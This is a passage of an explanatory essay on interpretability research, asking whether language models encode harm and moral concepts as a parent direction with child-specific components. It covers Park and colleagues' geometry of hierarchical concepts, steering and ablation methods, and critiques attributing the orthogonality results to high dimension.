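# Whether language models arrange moral and harm concepts as a hierarchy, and what an edit to the general concept would reach

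## What does it mean for a language model to hold a general moral concept and its special cases?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time, using long lists of numbers for its intermediate computations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these numbers. Shifting the numbers along one of these directions makes the output more cheerful, for example, or more likely to be a refusal, and shifting them the opposite way reverses the effect. If a model has one such direction for "harmful" and others for "fraud" and "violence", do the fraud and violence directions contain the harmful one, as the idea of fraud contains the idea of harm? And would changing the harmful direction also change the other two?

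The answer matters most to people who hope to correct a model's values by editing its internals. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI alignment research), makes the boldest proposal, which is to find the model's internal concept for whatever it ought to pursue, such as human values, and direct the model's planning toward it. The post acknowledges that the first step may be hard, and suggests that "user intention" will probably be easier to express in a model's internal terms than "human values". One commenter doubts that models plan by a single search process that could be redirected. Goodfire's *intentional design* has the looser aim of using the study of model internals to guide models toward sharing our values. If the specific moral concepts depend on a general one, editing the general one might change them all. Otherwise an editor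 would have to find the concepts of fraud, violence, betrayal, neglect and dozens more, change each separately, and hope that the list was complete.

An edit to a model's judgment of one act may not carry over to rewordings of that act. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) changed single moral judgments in GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. One edit made "cheating on an exam" an example of "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". With ROME, a method that rewrites part of the weights (the model's stored numbers) in one layer, the new judgment became the top prediction almost every time but carried over to rewordings only 0.27 of the time. With LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, it carried over 0.86 of the time. Ripa and Davies attribute ROME's lower score to the way it ties the change to the particular words that name the act, so the failure may reflect the method more than how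 the model arranges moral concepts. Still, there is little reason to expect an edit that misses a paraphrase to reach a whole family of concepts.

### From activations to words

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The running total for a token at a given layer is its activation. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looks for moral concepts in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. Those numbers fix a point in a space with 2,048 axes, just as two numbers fix a point on a map, and lengths and angles work the same way in both.

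The last activation has to become a choice of word. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, build their theory on this step. The model stores a vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. To score a candidate, it multiplies the final activation λ(x) with that vector, number by number, and adds up the products (a dot product). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

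P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Adding a vector v to the final activation therefore multiplies the odds of token y against token y′ by exp(v · (γ(y) − γ(y′))). If v raises the score of "scam" by one and leaves the score of "deal" unchanged, the odds of "scam" against "deal" rise by a factor of about 2.7. The effect of adding a fixed vector on the model's choice of words is thus predictable, at least at this last step. Most experiments on moral and harm concepts intervene in the middle layers, where the model still has many computations to perform before the output. Park, Choe and colleagues' theory does not cover those layers.

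The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, in which some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all are. The weak form is enough for practical work on changing models, and *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explicitly does not assume that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model. Finding a direction for sentiment is therefore no evidence that a moral concept such as loyalty has one, and each concept has to be tested separately.

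Park, Choe and colleagues start from a definition in which a direction represents a concept if adding any positive amount of it makes the concept more likely in the output without affecting independent concepts. For example, changing male to female should not change French to English. Since any positive amount will do, the direction has no set length, and without lengths, directions can't be added or subtracted. A concept vector is a direction with a definite length, so we can subtract the vector for a general concept (the parent) from the vector for a special case of it (the child) to find what the child adds. Park, Choe and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions this difference is at right angles to the parent vector.

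### Measuring an angle

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

If harm is an arrow three steps east on a flat map, (3, 0), and fraud is an arrow three steps east and two north, (3, 2), their dot product is 3 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 9. The arrows' lengths are 3 and √13, about 3.61, so their cosine is 9 / 10.8, or 0.83. Fraud therefore points mostly in the same direction as harm and partly in another. Subtracting harm from fraud leaves (0, 2), two steps north, which has a cosine of 0 with harm. This remainder is the component specific to the child concept, fraud.

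Real models give comparable figures for ordinary parent and child concepts. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 for pairs such as mammal and dog, drawn from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into hierarchies. That is very high in 2,048 dimensions, where random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically around 0.02. On a flat map, two random directions often have a cosine of 0.72 or more. Even a cosine of 0.25 is a real overlap in 2,048 dimensions, though it looks small.

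### Finding a direction

The simpler of the two common methods records a model's activations on texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, did this for harm in three models of seven to nine billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording and opposite intent, such as how to use a stolen ID to file for someone's tax refund and how to file one's own refund correctly. They computed a vector for each of 11 categories, including fraud and deception, malware, and a joint category of hate, harassment and violence, using 100 pairs per category. They then computed one general harm vector from another 100 pairs pooled from all categories.

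The other method trains a probe, a linear classifier that learns one weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. The weights form a list as long as the activation, so they define a direction. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of the six domains of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each probe learned 2,048 weights and one offset from 64 sentences, half of them moral and half neutral. With so few examples, many different directions separate the groups perfectly, so he retrained each probe on 200 resamplings of the data and checked how much the direction changed. In the later layers, most retrained directions had a cosine above 0.8 with the original, but in the first six layers most were slightly below 0.8.

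The difference of averages and the best separator can point in different directions, even with unlimited data. Suppose the averages of two groups of texts differ equally along two axes, but the texts within each group vary more along the first axis (variance 4) than the second (variance 1). The difference of averages points midway between the axes, while the best separator leans toward the second because the first is noisier. The cosine between them is 0.86. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, constructed a continuous range of directions between these two extremes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They tested which directions were best for detection and which were best for changing the output, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant. The best direction for changing the output was closer to the difference of averages than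 the best detector was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. They computed their detectors from a formula instead of training them, so the exact gap may not carry over to trained probes like Reblitz-Richardson's.

A moral example supports the same conclusion. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, a 2026 study of how models rate competitive and prosocial motives, found that the probe direction was unusable for intervention in Gemma 4 12B. The study shifted the ratings with differences between averages instead.

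Both methods can also find a direction that mixes the intended concept with others. Models pack more concepts into an activation than it has dimensions, so directions overlap, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from limited examples may pick up whatever else occurs with the concept. Violent texts are often angry, so a "violence" direction may be partly an anger direction, and a "general harm" direction may be partly a direction for upsetting topics.

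### Testing a direction

Researchers intervene on a model's activations because a concept can be detectable there without the model using it. In steering, they add a vector along the concept's direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the concept would predict. This tests whether the direction is enough to produce a behaviour. In ablation, they remove the part of the activation along the direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the new activation is h − (h · v)v. On the map above, ablating harm turns fraud's (3, 2) into (0, 2).

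Either test needs a control, since any large enough disturbance will change something. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated a direction tied to a response pattern it calls derailing. Derailments fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction of the same length left the counts at 19 and 23, so the drop is specific to the ablated direction.

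*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model may make little use of information that a probe can detect in it. In two small Qwen2.5 models, probes given only scores on eight emotion directions could tell positive from negative tweets with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy. Removing emotion content lowered the models' own accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than a random removal matched in size. On film reviews, the difference was even smaller and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The matching limits how much emotion content each removal takes out, so these results do not prove that the models ignore it. They do show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much an edit would accomplish.

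The strength of an edit also affects what it reaches. In the Gemma experiment, a modest push along the direction from prosocial to competitive motives selectively affected particular items. A push twice as large lost this selectivity and changed ratings of unrelated items too. Steering hard enough along a general harm direction will affect every specific harm, so that effect alone would be weak evidence of a hierarchy.

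### Three possible arrangements

With these tools the opening question has three possible answers, which Reblitz-Richardson calls collapse, isolation and integration. In a collapse, the directions for specific concepts are all really one direction, and the model registers that a text concerns morality without telling one kind of concern from another. The cosines between specific concepts approach 1. In isolation, each concept has a direction of its own that is unrelated to the rest, and the cosines approach 0. Integration lies between: every specific concept has a part in common with the others and a part of its own. (Reblitz-Richardson also asks that the pattern of overlaps match known relations from moral psychology, a stronger demand than a shared part.)

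The map needs a third axis to show all three. In this invented example the first axis is harm, and ablation removes it.

| Arrangement | Fraud | Violence | Cosine of fraud and violence | After ablating harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided direction | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | nothing left of either |
| Unrelated directions | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | both unchanged |
| Shared part plus specific parts | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 0, 2) | 0.69 | (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) |

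If the first row describes real models, a single edit to the general concept (a parent-level edit) changes every special case, but no one can adjust fraud without also adjusting violence. If the second row does, a parent-level edit changes none of the special cases, and each one needs a separate edit. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the moral foundations correspond to highly separable directions and that steering along them shifts a model's moral outputs. This is evidence against the first row, but either of the other two could still be correct.

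The second and third rows are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. A general harm vector computed from pooled examples is roughly the average of the specific ones, and an average overlaps with the vectors that went into it even if they have nothing in common. For example, eleven perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.30 with their average. The overlap between siblings, the special cases of one parent, is therefore more informative, but it depends on the method. For the same six foundations, Reblitz-Richardson obtained an average cosine of about 0.22 from probe weights and 0.41 from differences of averages.

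In the third row, we can't tell from the angles alone what an edit would do, because that also depends on what the leftover parts do once the shared part is gone. Fraud without its harm component might be a harmless topic, something like "transactions and paperwork", or it might still carry some of what makes fraud wrong. Park, Jeong and colleagues tested this by subtracting from each category vector its component along the general harm vector, then steering the models with the remainder while they judged whether a harmless request could cause harm. The remainder for hate, harassment and violence made all three models much more likely to answer that it could, while the remainder for fraud and deception had little or no effect. The researchers added these remainders and did not delete the general vector, so we can only infer what an edit would do. If the pattern holds for deletion, removing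 "harmful" would take most of the harm out of fraud but leave a good deal of it in violence.

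## How do Park and colleagues represent parent concepts, child concepts and categories?

Park and colleagues (Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch, a different team from the one that computed the 11 harm vectors) worked out the theory behind the third arrangement, a shared part plus specific parts, in an ICLR 2025 paper. They argue that if a vector represents "animal", adding it should make the model more likely to choose animal words without changing the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word. With a suitable way of measuring angles, this requirement means that the vector for a parent concept, such as "animal", is at right angles to whatever a child concept, such as "mammal", adds to it.

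### Choosing how to measure an angle

The softmax formula multiplies context vectors (the final activations λ(x)) by word vectors γ(y). It never multiplies two context vectors together, so the model's predictions do not determine the angle between them. For example, the context vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we double the first number in every word vector and halve the first number in every context vector, every score and probability stays the same, but the context vectors become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6. Whether two concepts are perpendicular therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

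Park and colleagues take their choice from earlier work by three of the four, which introduced the causal inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as sex and language can. A causal inner product is a way of multiplying vectors under which the directions of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. It amounts to a change of coordinates for both kinds of vector:

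g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x),

where A is an invertible matrix and γ₀ is a new origin for the word vectors. Moving the origin adds the same amount to every word's score, which makes no difference to softmax, and the two uses of A cancel. The model's predictions are unchanged, and the ordinary dot product in the new coordinates is the causal inner product. Each concept also now has one direction where it had two. The step from "king" to "queen" among word vectors points the same way as the step from "He is the" to "She is the" among context vectors. Later papers, among them *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), use the same shared space.

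To estimate A, Park and colleagues whiten the word vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ]).

Park and colleagues subtract the average word vector, then rescale the axes so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction and no two axes are correlated. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats this covariance formula as one example of a causal inner product. The right angles it produces are approximate. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same formula and expects independent concepts only to "tend to" be perpendicular. It interprets the remaining overlaps as a sign that the concepts are associated.

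### Parents and children as lists of words

The earlier theory covered concepts that pairs of words can define, such as male and female. "Animal" and "fraud" have no such pairs. Park and colleagues therefore add a second kind of concept, the binary feature, which is either present or absent. For example, the feature *is_animal* is present when the model's output will be about an animal. A binary contrast is between two values, such as mammal and bird.

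Park and colleagues define the hierarchy using sets of vocabulary tokens. Each attribute w has a set Y(w) of tokens that have it, so Y(mammal) includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". An attribute z is subordinate to w if Y(z) lies entirely inside Y(w). Mammal is subordinate to animal because every mammal word is also an animal word. A contrast is subordinate to another concept if both of its sides fall under a single value of that concept. Dog against cat is subordinate to mammal, and parrot against eagle is subordinate to the set {mammal, bird, fish}, since both are birds. Dog against eagle is not subordinate to bird against mammal, because a dog is a mammal and an eagle is a bird.

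Under this definition, "harm" would be the property that the model is about to write a harm word. That is closest to moral salience, the fact that a text concerns morality. The word list does not distinguish "embezzlement" in a neutral news report from "embezzlement" in a condemnation.

### What an "animal" vector must leave alone

Under the earlier definition, a vector represents a concept if adding it makes the concept more probable and doesn't affect causally separable concepts. Park and colleagues also require it to leave the probabilities of all subordinate concepts unchanged. Without this requirement, a vector that raised "dog" far more than "sparrow" could still count as the vector for animal, although it would be a blend of animal and mammal.

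This definition is strict enough to give each feature a length. Suppose a direction of length 1 represents harm, and take two harm words, "assault" and "embezzlement". The choice between them is subordinate to harm, so adding the harm direction must leave their odds unchanged. By the softmax formula, this happens only if both words have the same dot product with the harm direction. The same argument applies to every pair of harm words and to every pair of other words, so all harm words share one value along the direction, and all other words, such as "table" and "Tuesday", share another. Adding the direction must make harm words more probable, so their value is the higher one.

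The gap between the two values is a positive constant, b. By moving the origin, Park and colleagues set the value of the other words to 0 and that of the harm words to b. They then define the concept vector as the direction with length b, so a longer vector means that the concept's words are farther from the rest of the vocabulary along that direction. If the space has as many causally separable attributes as dimensions, all with linear representations, the same origin works for all of them.

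### A worked example with three vectors

Take these invented concept vectors:

- harm = (2, 0, 0)
- violence = (2, 1, 0)
- fraud = (2, 0, 1)

Violence minus harm is (0, 1, 0), and fraud minus harm is (0, 0, 1). Harm has a dot product of 0 with each difference, so both child-specific components are perpendicular to the parent. The dot product of violence and fraud is 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 4, and each has length √5, so their cosine similarity is 4/5, or 0.8. This high similarity comes entirely from the harm component they share.

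Four invented word vectors fit these concepts exactly: "assault" (2, 1, −4), "embezzlement" (2, −4, 1), "neglect" (2, −4, −4) and "table" (0, 0, 0). The harm value of 2 alone would give "neglect" a score of 4 on the violence vector, so it needs −4 on the second axis to bring that score down to 0. The table shows how much each word's score changes when each vector is added to the context.

| Vector added | "assault" | "embezzlement" | "neglect" | "table" |
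|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| violence | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| violence minus harm | +1 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| violence minus fraud | +5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Adding harm multiplies the odds of each harm word against "table" by e⁴, about 55, and does not change the odds among the three harm words. Adding violence raises the odds of only "assault".

### How the right angle follows

The row for violence minus harm contains the main step of the proof. Adding this difference favours "assault" over the other harm words and does not change the odds between "embezzlement" and "neglect", so it is the direction for the contrast between violent harm and all other harm. Both sides of that contrast are harms, so the contrast is subordinate to harm, and adding harm must not change it. In the causal inner product, a vector that does not change a contrast is perpendicular to the direction of that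 contrast. Harm must therefore be perpendicular to violence minus harm.

The theorem has four parts, which Park and colleagues prove under the assumption that all the vectors exist:

| These two vectors are perpendicular | Example |
|---|---|
| a parent, and a child minus that parent | animal, and mammal − animal |
| a parent, and the difference between two of its children | animal, and bird − mammal |
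| the difference between two parents, and the difference between two children of one of them | animal − plant, and bird − mammal |
| a child minus its parent, and a grandchild minus the child | mammal − animal, and dog − mammal |

The result for two children follows by subtraction. Bird minus animal and mammal minus animal are both perpendicular to animal, so their difference, bird minus mammal, is too. The result for two parents also requires plant to be perpendicular to bird minus mammal. This holds because birds and mammals are both non-plants, and adding the plant vector must not make one non-plant more likely relative to another.

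The grandchild result follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Add a fourth axis to the harm example and let torture, a special case of violence, be (2, 1, 0, 1). The squared lengths of harm, violence and torture are 4, 5 and 6. The squared distance is 1 from harm to violence, 1 from violence to torture, and 2 from harm to torture. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the three points form a right triangle with the right angle at violence. Each step down the hierarchy is thus perpendicular to the steps before it.

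The requirement about odds does not by itself guarantee these right angles. Suppose violence were (3, 1) and harm (2, 0) in a space with two axes. Violent words at (2, 4), other harm words at (2, −6) and all remaining words at (0, 0) would meet every requirement about odds. Yet violence minus harm would be (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to harm. The causal inner product rules this case out because it requires a concept to have the same direction among word vectors as among context vectors. Here the step from other harm words to violent words is (0, 10), which points in a different direction from (1, 1). So the theorem depends on how well whitening recovers the shared space. When Park and colleagues tested this by centring the word vectors without whitening them, parents and child-specific components were no longer close to perpendicular. Most studies of moral and harm concepts use ordinary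 cosines without this whitening.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical pattern to how often words occur near one another. Word2vec is an older method for learning word vectors from neighbouring words. In its vectors for symmetrical branches of WordNet, the main axes of variation separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later. Language models show the same splits. On this account, the pattern "need not arise from exact orthogonal concept directions". If that is right, harm words could form a tree because of the texts they share, and that tree would not guarantee that an edit to harm leaves the balance between fraud and violence unchanged.

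### Categories as solids

Park and colleagues represent a category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile}, as a polytope. The vector of each value is a corner, and the polytope is the convex hull of the corners, meaning all the points that are weighted averages of them. In the harm example, {violence, fraud} is the line segment from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1). Every point on it has a first coordinate of 2, so the segment is perpendicular to the harm axis. The theorem for siblings shows that differences between the corners are always perpendicular to the parent.

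Any list of concepts has a polytope by definition, even {dog, sandwich, running}, as Park and colleagues point out. For natural categories, whose values exclude one another, they prove that the k corners form a simplex with k − 1 dimensions if every way of dividing the probability among the k values has some context vector that produces it. Three values give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron.

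The proof starts with three values, such as mammal, bird and fish. If their vectors lay on one line, no movement along it could make fish more probable without also changing the odds of mammal against bird. If the vectors form a triangle, moving toward the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side makes fish more probable and leaves those odds unchanged. The proof extends to larger categories by induction. The conclusion that the vectors form a simplex is modest, because it only requires that no vector lies in the flat space through the others, and a few vectors in thousands of dimensions meet that condition almost automatically.

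A stronger consequence is that words of the same category should all land on the same point when projected onto the space spanned by the differences between corners, and words outside the category should land on 0. To illustrate this with familiar groups, rather than WordNet headings such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate", Park and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to generate word lists for mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, then checked them by hand. In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the words gathered around the corners, and the triangle for mammal, bird and fish was perpendicular to the animal vector.

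A whole hierarchy then becomes a set of polytopes in mutually perpendicular spaces, with one for plant and animal, another for the kinds of animal, and another for the kinds of mammal. Park and colleagues apply this to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activations into many separate features. Features for animal, mammal and bird would overlap heavily and might be hard to disentangle, so they suggest looking for animal, mammal minus animal, and bird minus animal. In the harm example, that means replacing three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.8 or more with (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

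### Estimating vectors for 957 concepts

The main experiments use Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Park and colleagues took the hierarchy from WordNet. For each entry, they gathered the words in that entry and every entry below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept entries with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. When a parent had only one child, they merged the two, and when a child had several parents, they used only one of the parents.

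They estimated each vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding the direction that best separates groups of points. With g_w standing for the whitened vectors of the words in category w, the formula is:

d = Cov(g_w)⁺ E(g_w), scaled to length 1, and then concept vector = (d · E(g_w)) d.

E(g_w) is the average of the category's word vectors. Whitening has already set the average of the whole vocabulary to 0, so E(g_w) is also the difference between the category's average and the vocabulary's. Multiplying by Cov(g_w)⁺, an inverse of the category's covariance, gives less weight to axes along which its words vary more. The last step sets the length to the average value of the category's words along d, which is the estimate of b. A covariance matrix for 2,048 axes has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 50 words. Park and colleagues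 therefore used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that pulls the estimate toward a simpler matrix. They also tried the plain average as the concept vector, but preferred the discriminant because a category's words were more spread out along the plain average.

To test whether the vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each one from 70% of a category's words and projected the other 30% onto it. They scaled the results so that words with the feature should score 1 and other words 0. For most noun concepts, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out average fell to about 0. This is good evidence for the length theorem, since a vector fitted to some mammal words also picks out mammal words left out of the fitting.

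As the theorem requires, the cosine between a parent vector and the child vector minus that parent was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy. The vectors for siblings such as mammal and bird overlapped, as expected if both contain the animal vector. Verbs showed the same pattern, as did nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. The near-zero cosines are weaker evidence than the held-out projections, because random vectors in high dimensions are also nearly perpendicular and a child's word list overlaps with its parent's.

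### Adding a parent contrast to the context

To check the effect on word choice, Park and colleagues also computed the vector for a contrast between two parents, such as animal minus plant, scaled it to length 1 and added it to the context. They then measured the change in the log-odds between pairs of words, first with one word from each parent and then with one word from each of two children under a single parent. They report the average change over all word pairs, with standard deviations.

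| Contrast added | Change between the parents' words | Change between the children's words |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A shift of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The definition requires the vector for animal to leave the odds between any two animal words unchanged. The average shift between mammal and reptile words is close to zero, but the odds more than triple for a pair one standard deviation above the average and fall to little more than a quarter of their original value for a pair one standard deviation below. The vector therefore preserves the balance between mammals and reptiles as groups but still favours some animals over others.

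The children's column is also an easier test to pass than it looks. After whitening, the vocabulary has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random words has a standard deviation of about 1.4 along any direction. The spreads in the children's column run from 1.14 to 1.54, and a random vector of length 1 would probably give similar spreads, with averages near zero. It would not give shifts of 5 to 14 between the parents' words, so the evidence for the finding depends on both columns together.

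The calculation has two further limits. Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for this table from all the words in each category, including the words they measured. The change in log-odds also depends only on the added vector and the two word vectors, not on any text, so it is the same in every context.

### Limits of the method

Whitening confines the method to the model's last step, because it uses the word vectors, which are combined with the context vectors only at the output. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question. They also assume that concepts have linear representations and derive what follows, but they do not explain why training would produce such representations. They doubt that training finds exact linear representations, and expect the words of a category to scatter around b, and other words around 0, with a spread that is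 small compared with b.

The method also requires each concept to be a single token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) argues that it therefore cannot handle "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player", because the name takes more than one token. That paper instead follows hierarchies of named entities through the intermediate layers. The objection is fairly strong for moral concepts, many of which are phrases, such as "breach of trust" or "cruelty to animals".

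The 957 concepts are ordinary nouns and verbs. The individual results that Park and colleagues present concern animals, plants, solids, fluids and people's occupations. They did not test a moral taxonomy or report separate results for words about harm.

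## Is the orthogonality of parent and child a real finding or an effect of high dimension?

Park and colleagues found right angles where their theory predicts them, but in a space of 2,048 dimensions nearly every pair of vectors is close to a right angle. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make this objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a 2025 post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, where they call the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true" in high dimensions. The objection holds for some of the results and fails for others.

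### How close two random vectors come to a right angle

The cosine between two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√n. Rotating the space does not change the angle between the vectors, so we can assume the first one lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The squares of that vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. The typical size of the cosine is the square root of that average.

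Two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.71 in two dimensions, but only 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. There, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.044 of zero, which means an angle between 87.5 and 92.5 degrees. A measured cosine of 0.01 between two concepts is therefore what chance alone would give.

### Emotions, nonsense and random word vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on two word lists where they did not expect the same geometry. ChatGPT wrote the lists, which come from an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. One sorts emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The other has five "nonsense" categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". Both lists produced the same right angles and simplices as the animal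 categories. The animal categories also kept their geometry when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained word vectors.

Golechha and colleagues expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, since the two are opposites, but found them roughly perpendicular. They add that this geometry makes it impossible to steer both ways along one direction. This part of the objection is weak. Park and colleagues' vector for joy separates joy words from the rest of the vocabulary, and most of the rest, such as "table" and "Tuesday", is not sad. Reversing the vector makes joy words less likely than all other words. To move the model from sadness to joy, one can add the joy vector minus the sadness vector, whatever the angle between them. If anything, the theory predicts a positive cosine, because joy and sadness are both emotions. The same holds for moral opposites, so reversing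 a vector for care need not produce cruelty.

Golechha and colleagues' argument about whitening is stronger. When a space has at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular to one another. They invent a hierarchy for six tokens, a to f, in which a, b and c are "bleggs" and only a is a "lant". Their post writes the blegg vector as a + b + c, and its dot product with lant minus blegg is then 1 − 3 = −2. Park and colleagues' rule for lengths requires the average, (a + b + c)/3, which makes the dot product 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. With that correction, the meaningless hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its word vectors can be only approximately perpendicular.

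### Where the right angle between parent and child comes from

The zero in the blegg example depends on the word "a", which belongs to both lists. High dimension alone would not produce it. If the parent and the child were unrelated random vectors of equal length, they would be nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the parent from the child would then leave a vector whose cosine with the parent is about −0.71, because the child has almost no component along the parent to cancel the subtraction. The cosine is zero only if the child's component along the parent equals the parent vector.

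Park and colleagues ran this comparison by replacing each child's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosines were far from zero, so the parent-child result is not a by-product of high dimension. The control does not support another of their results, that a parent is perpendicular to the difference between two of its children, because random vectors pass that test too.

Shared words are a more serious problem, because the estimates for a parent and its child use some of the same data. When Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors but kept the word lists the same, the parent vector and the child-specific component were still perpendicular.

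An idealised case shows why. Suppose an animal list has 100 words and a mammal list has 40 of them. Suppose also that the shuffled word vectors are perpendicular with length 1, and that each concept vector is the plain average of its list. The dot product of two concept vectors is then the number of shared words divided by the product of the list sizes. For animal and mammal that is 40/(100 × 40) = 0.01, and for animal with itself it is 100/(100 × 100) = 0.01. The dot product of the animal vector with the difference between the mammal and animal vectors is therefore 0, whatever the words mean.

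Park and colleagues therefore drew an independent 70% sample of the words for each concept, so a sampled child word is often missing from the parent's sample. In the idealised case, the samples have 70 and 28 words, with about 20 in common. The dot product of animal and mammal is still about 0.01, but that of animal with itself rises to 70/(70 × 70) = 0.014. The dot product of animal with the difference between mammal and animal is therefore negative, and the cosine is −0.21. Park and colleagues' shuffled vectors gave about −0.2, roughly nine times the size of the typical chance cosine, while Gemma's real vectors stayed close to zero. The words of a real category must therefore have something in common that is still present when the two samples differ.

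This evidence is weaker than it looks because the lists count plurals and capitalised forms as separate tokens, so "dog" may fall in one sample and "dogs" in the other. If their vectors are close, the real samples still overlap in substance, and part of the result may come from variants of the same word.

The other weakness affects any study that computes a general vector by pooling specific ones. If the parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, the child-specific components (each child's vector minus the parent's) add up to zero, and so do their dot products with the parent. The dot products therefore cannot all be positive or all be negative. With only two children, the parent is exactly perpendicular to both child-specific components whenever the children's vectors have the same length. A general harm vector averaged from fraud and violence vectors of equal length would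 therefore be perpendicular to what is specific to each, even if fraud and violence had nothing in common.

### What is left of the objection

Golechha and colleagues addressed the 2024 workshop version of the paper, and the figure number they cite for the simplex plot differs from the one in the later version. Their post doesn't discuss the random-parent or independent-sample controls, although their conference poster makes the same objection to the ICLR paper.

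The objection still holds for the simplices, because almost any handful of vectors forms one in 2,048 dimensions, and another random vector would almost never fall inside it. The plot of the animal categories adds little, because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from the same words it displays. With far more dimensions than words, an estimator can find a direction along which almost any set of words has nearly the same value. This is probably why the nonsense categories have equally neat corners. The held-out words are a better test because they were not used in the estimate, and the shuffled vectors failed it.

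High dimension also doesn't explain the similarity between siblings. In Gemma, the cosine between two concept vectors follows their distance in WordNet. After shuffling, parent and child vectors still overlap because their lists overlap, but sibling vectors become nearly perpendicular. If the theory holds and two sibling vectors have equal length, their cosine is the fraction of each one's squared length that comes from the parent.

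Shuffling is a lenient baseline, though. Beating it shows only that siblings resemble each other more than random words do. Fraud and violence might resemble each other because both are abstract nouns, unpleasant, or common in news reports. Showing that they share a moral parent therefore requires comparing them with non-moral concepts that are otherwise similar.

### How word co-occurrence could produce the hierarchy

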